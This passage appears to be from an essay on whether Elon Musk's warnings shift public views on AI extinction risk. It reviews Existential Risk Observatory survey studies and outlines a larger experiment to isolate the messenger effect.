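The closest anyone seems to have come to testing whether Musk changes minds about AI extinction was a December 2022 study, weeks after he bought Twitter. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise public awareness of such dangers, showed ten articles and videos to American and Dutch volunteers. One was a video titled as Musk's "last warning" about AI. Fifty volunteers read or watched each item, and estimated before and after the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century. The average estimate across all ten items rose from 13.5% to 20.3% (Otto 2023, *Paper Summary*).

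Readers of that summary immediately began arguing about Musk. Geoffrey Miller suggested that a CNN clip featuring Stephen Hawking had done especially well because Hawking, unlike Musk, wasn't polarising. Jakub Kraus replied that the clip also mentioned Musk and was mostly an interview with a documentary maker, and that an article mainly about Hawking had unremarkable results.

The study can't settle the argument, because the items differed in speaker, script, length and style. Fifty people are also too few, since if 40% of them become more aware of the danger, the true figure could be anywhere from 26 to 54%. The results for most of the ten items fell within a similar range. The volunteers also came from an online panel that leans heavily to the left, so the researchers could learn little about Republicans from them.

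In a second round in April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory compared news outlets. Awareness rose among 52% of people who read an item from The Economist and about 30% of those who saw one from Fox News, which fewer of them trusted. The gap may reflect a messenger effect, but the outlets had also carried different stories. The Fox video had about the same effect as The Economist item on people's estimates of the chance of extinction.

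### What a decisive test would need

A researcher could fairly easily adapt the Obama and Trump experiment to Musk. It would use one short warning about AI extinction that Musk has actually given, in words Hinton could also truthfully endorse, to avoid deceiving participants. Six groups in each party would be enough. One would get no message, and another would get the warning with no name attached. The other four would get the warning from Musk, the warning from Musk with a reminder that he owns an AI company, the warning from Hinton, and Musk talking about rockets, which would replace the turkey in the original experiment.

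| Comparison | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Unnamed warning against no message | How persuasive the words are |
| Musk's warning against the unnamed one | What his name adds or takes away |
| Musk's warning with and without the reminder | Whether building AI makes him look insincere |
| Hinton's warning against the unnamed one | Whether any famous name has the same effect |
| Musk on rockets against no message | Whether thinking about Musk is enough to change views on AI |

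Unlike the polls, this design could show whether Musk's followers adopt the warning, whether his opponents reject it, and whether people in both parties think he is insincere, even if these effects cancel out in the national average.

An experiment to test whether Musk's name changes minds would have to be large. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference between two groups, a researcher needs about 1,570 people in each. Six groups in each of two parties would require nearly 19,000 people, more than the immigration experiment but within reach of a well-funded pollster. The survey should ask about extinction, regulation and everyday worries separately, and question the same people again a few weeks later to see whether any effect lasts long enough to change an election.

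When a study compares the warning with and without Musk's name, people who already think of it as his will react to him in both versions. The two versions would then score the same, and Musk would appear harmless. Researchers could get around this by asking the people who saw no name who they think said it and which party that person supports. Their answers would directly measure whether people associate the warning with a party.

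Even then, the results would reflect how Americans see Musk now, after DOGE, Grok's undressing of people in photographs and Trump's hoax posts. To measure how his changing reputation altered the warning's effect, researchers would have needed to run the experiment in 2021, before he sided with the Republicans, and keep repeating it.
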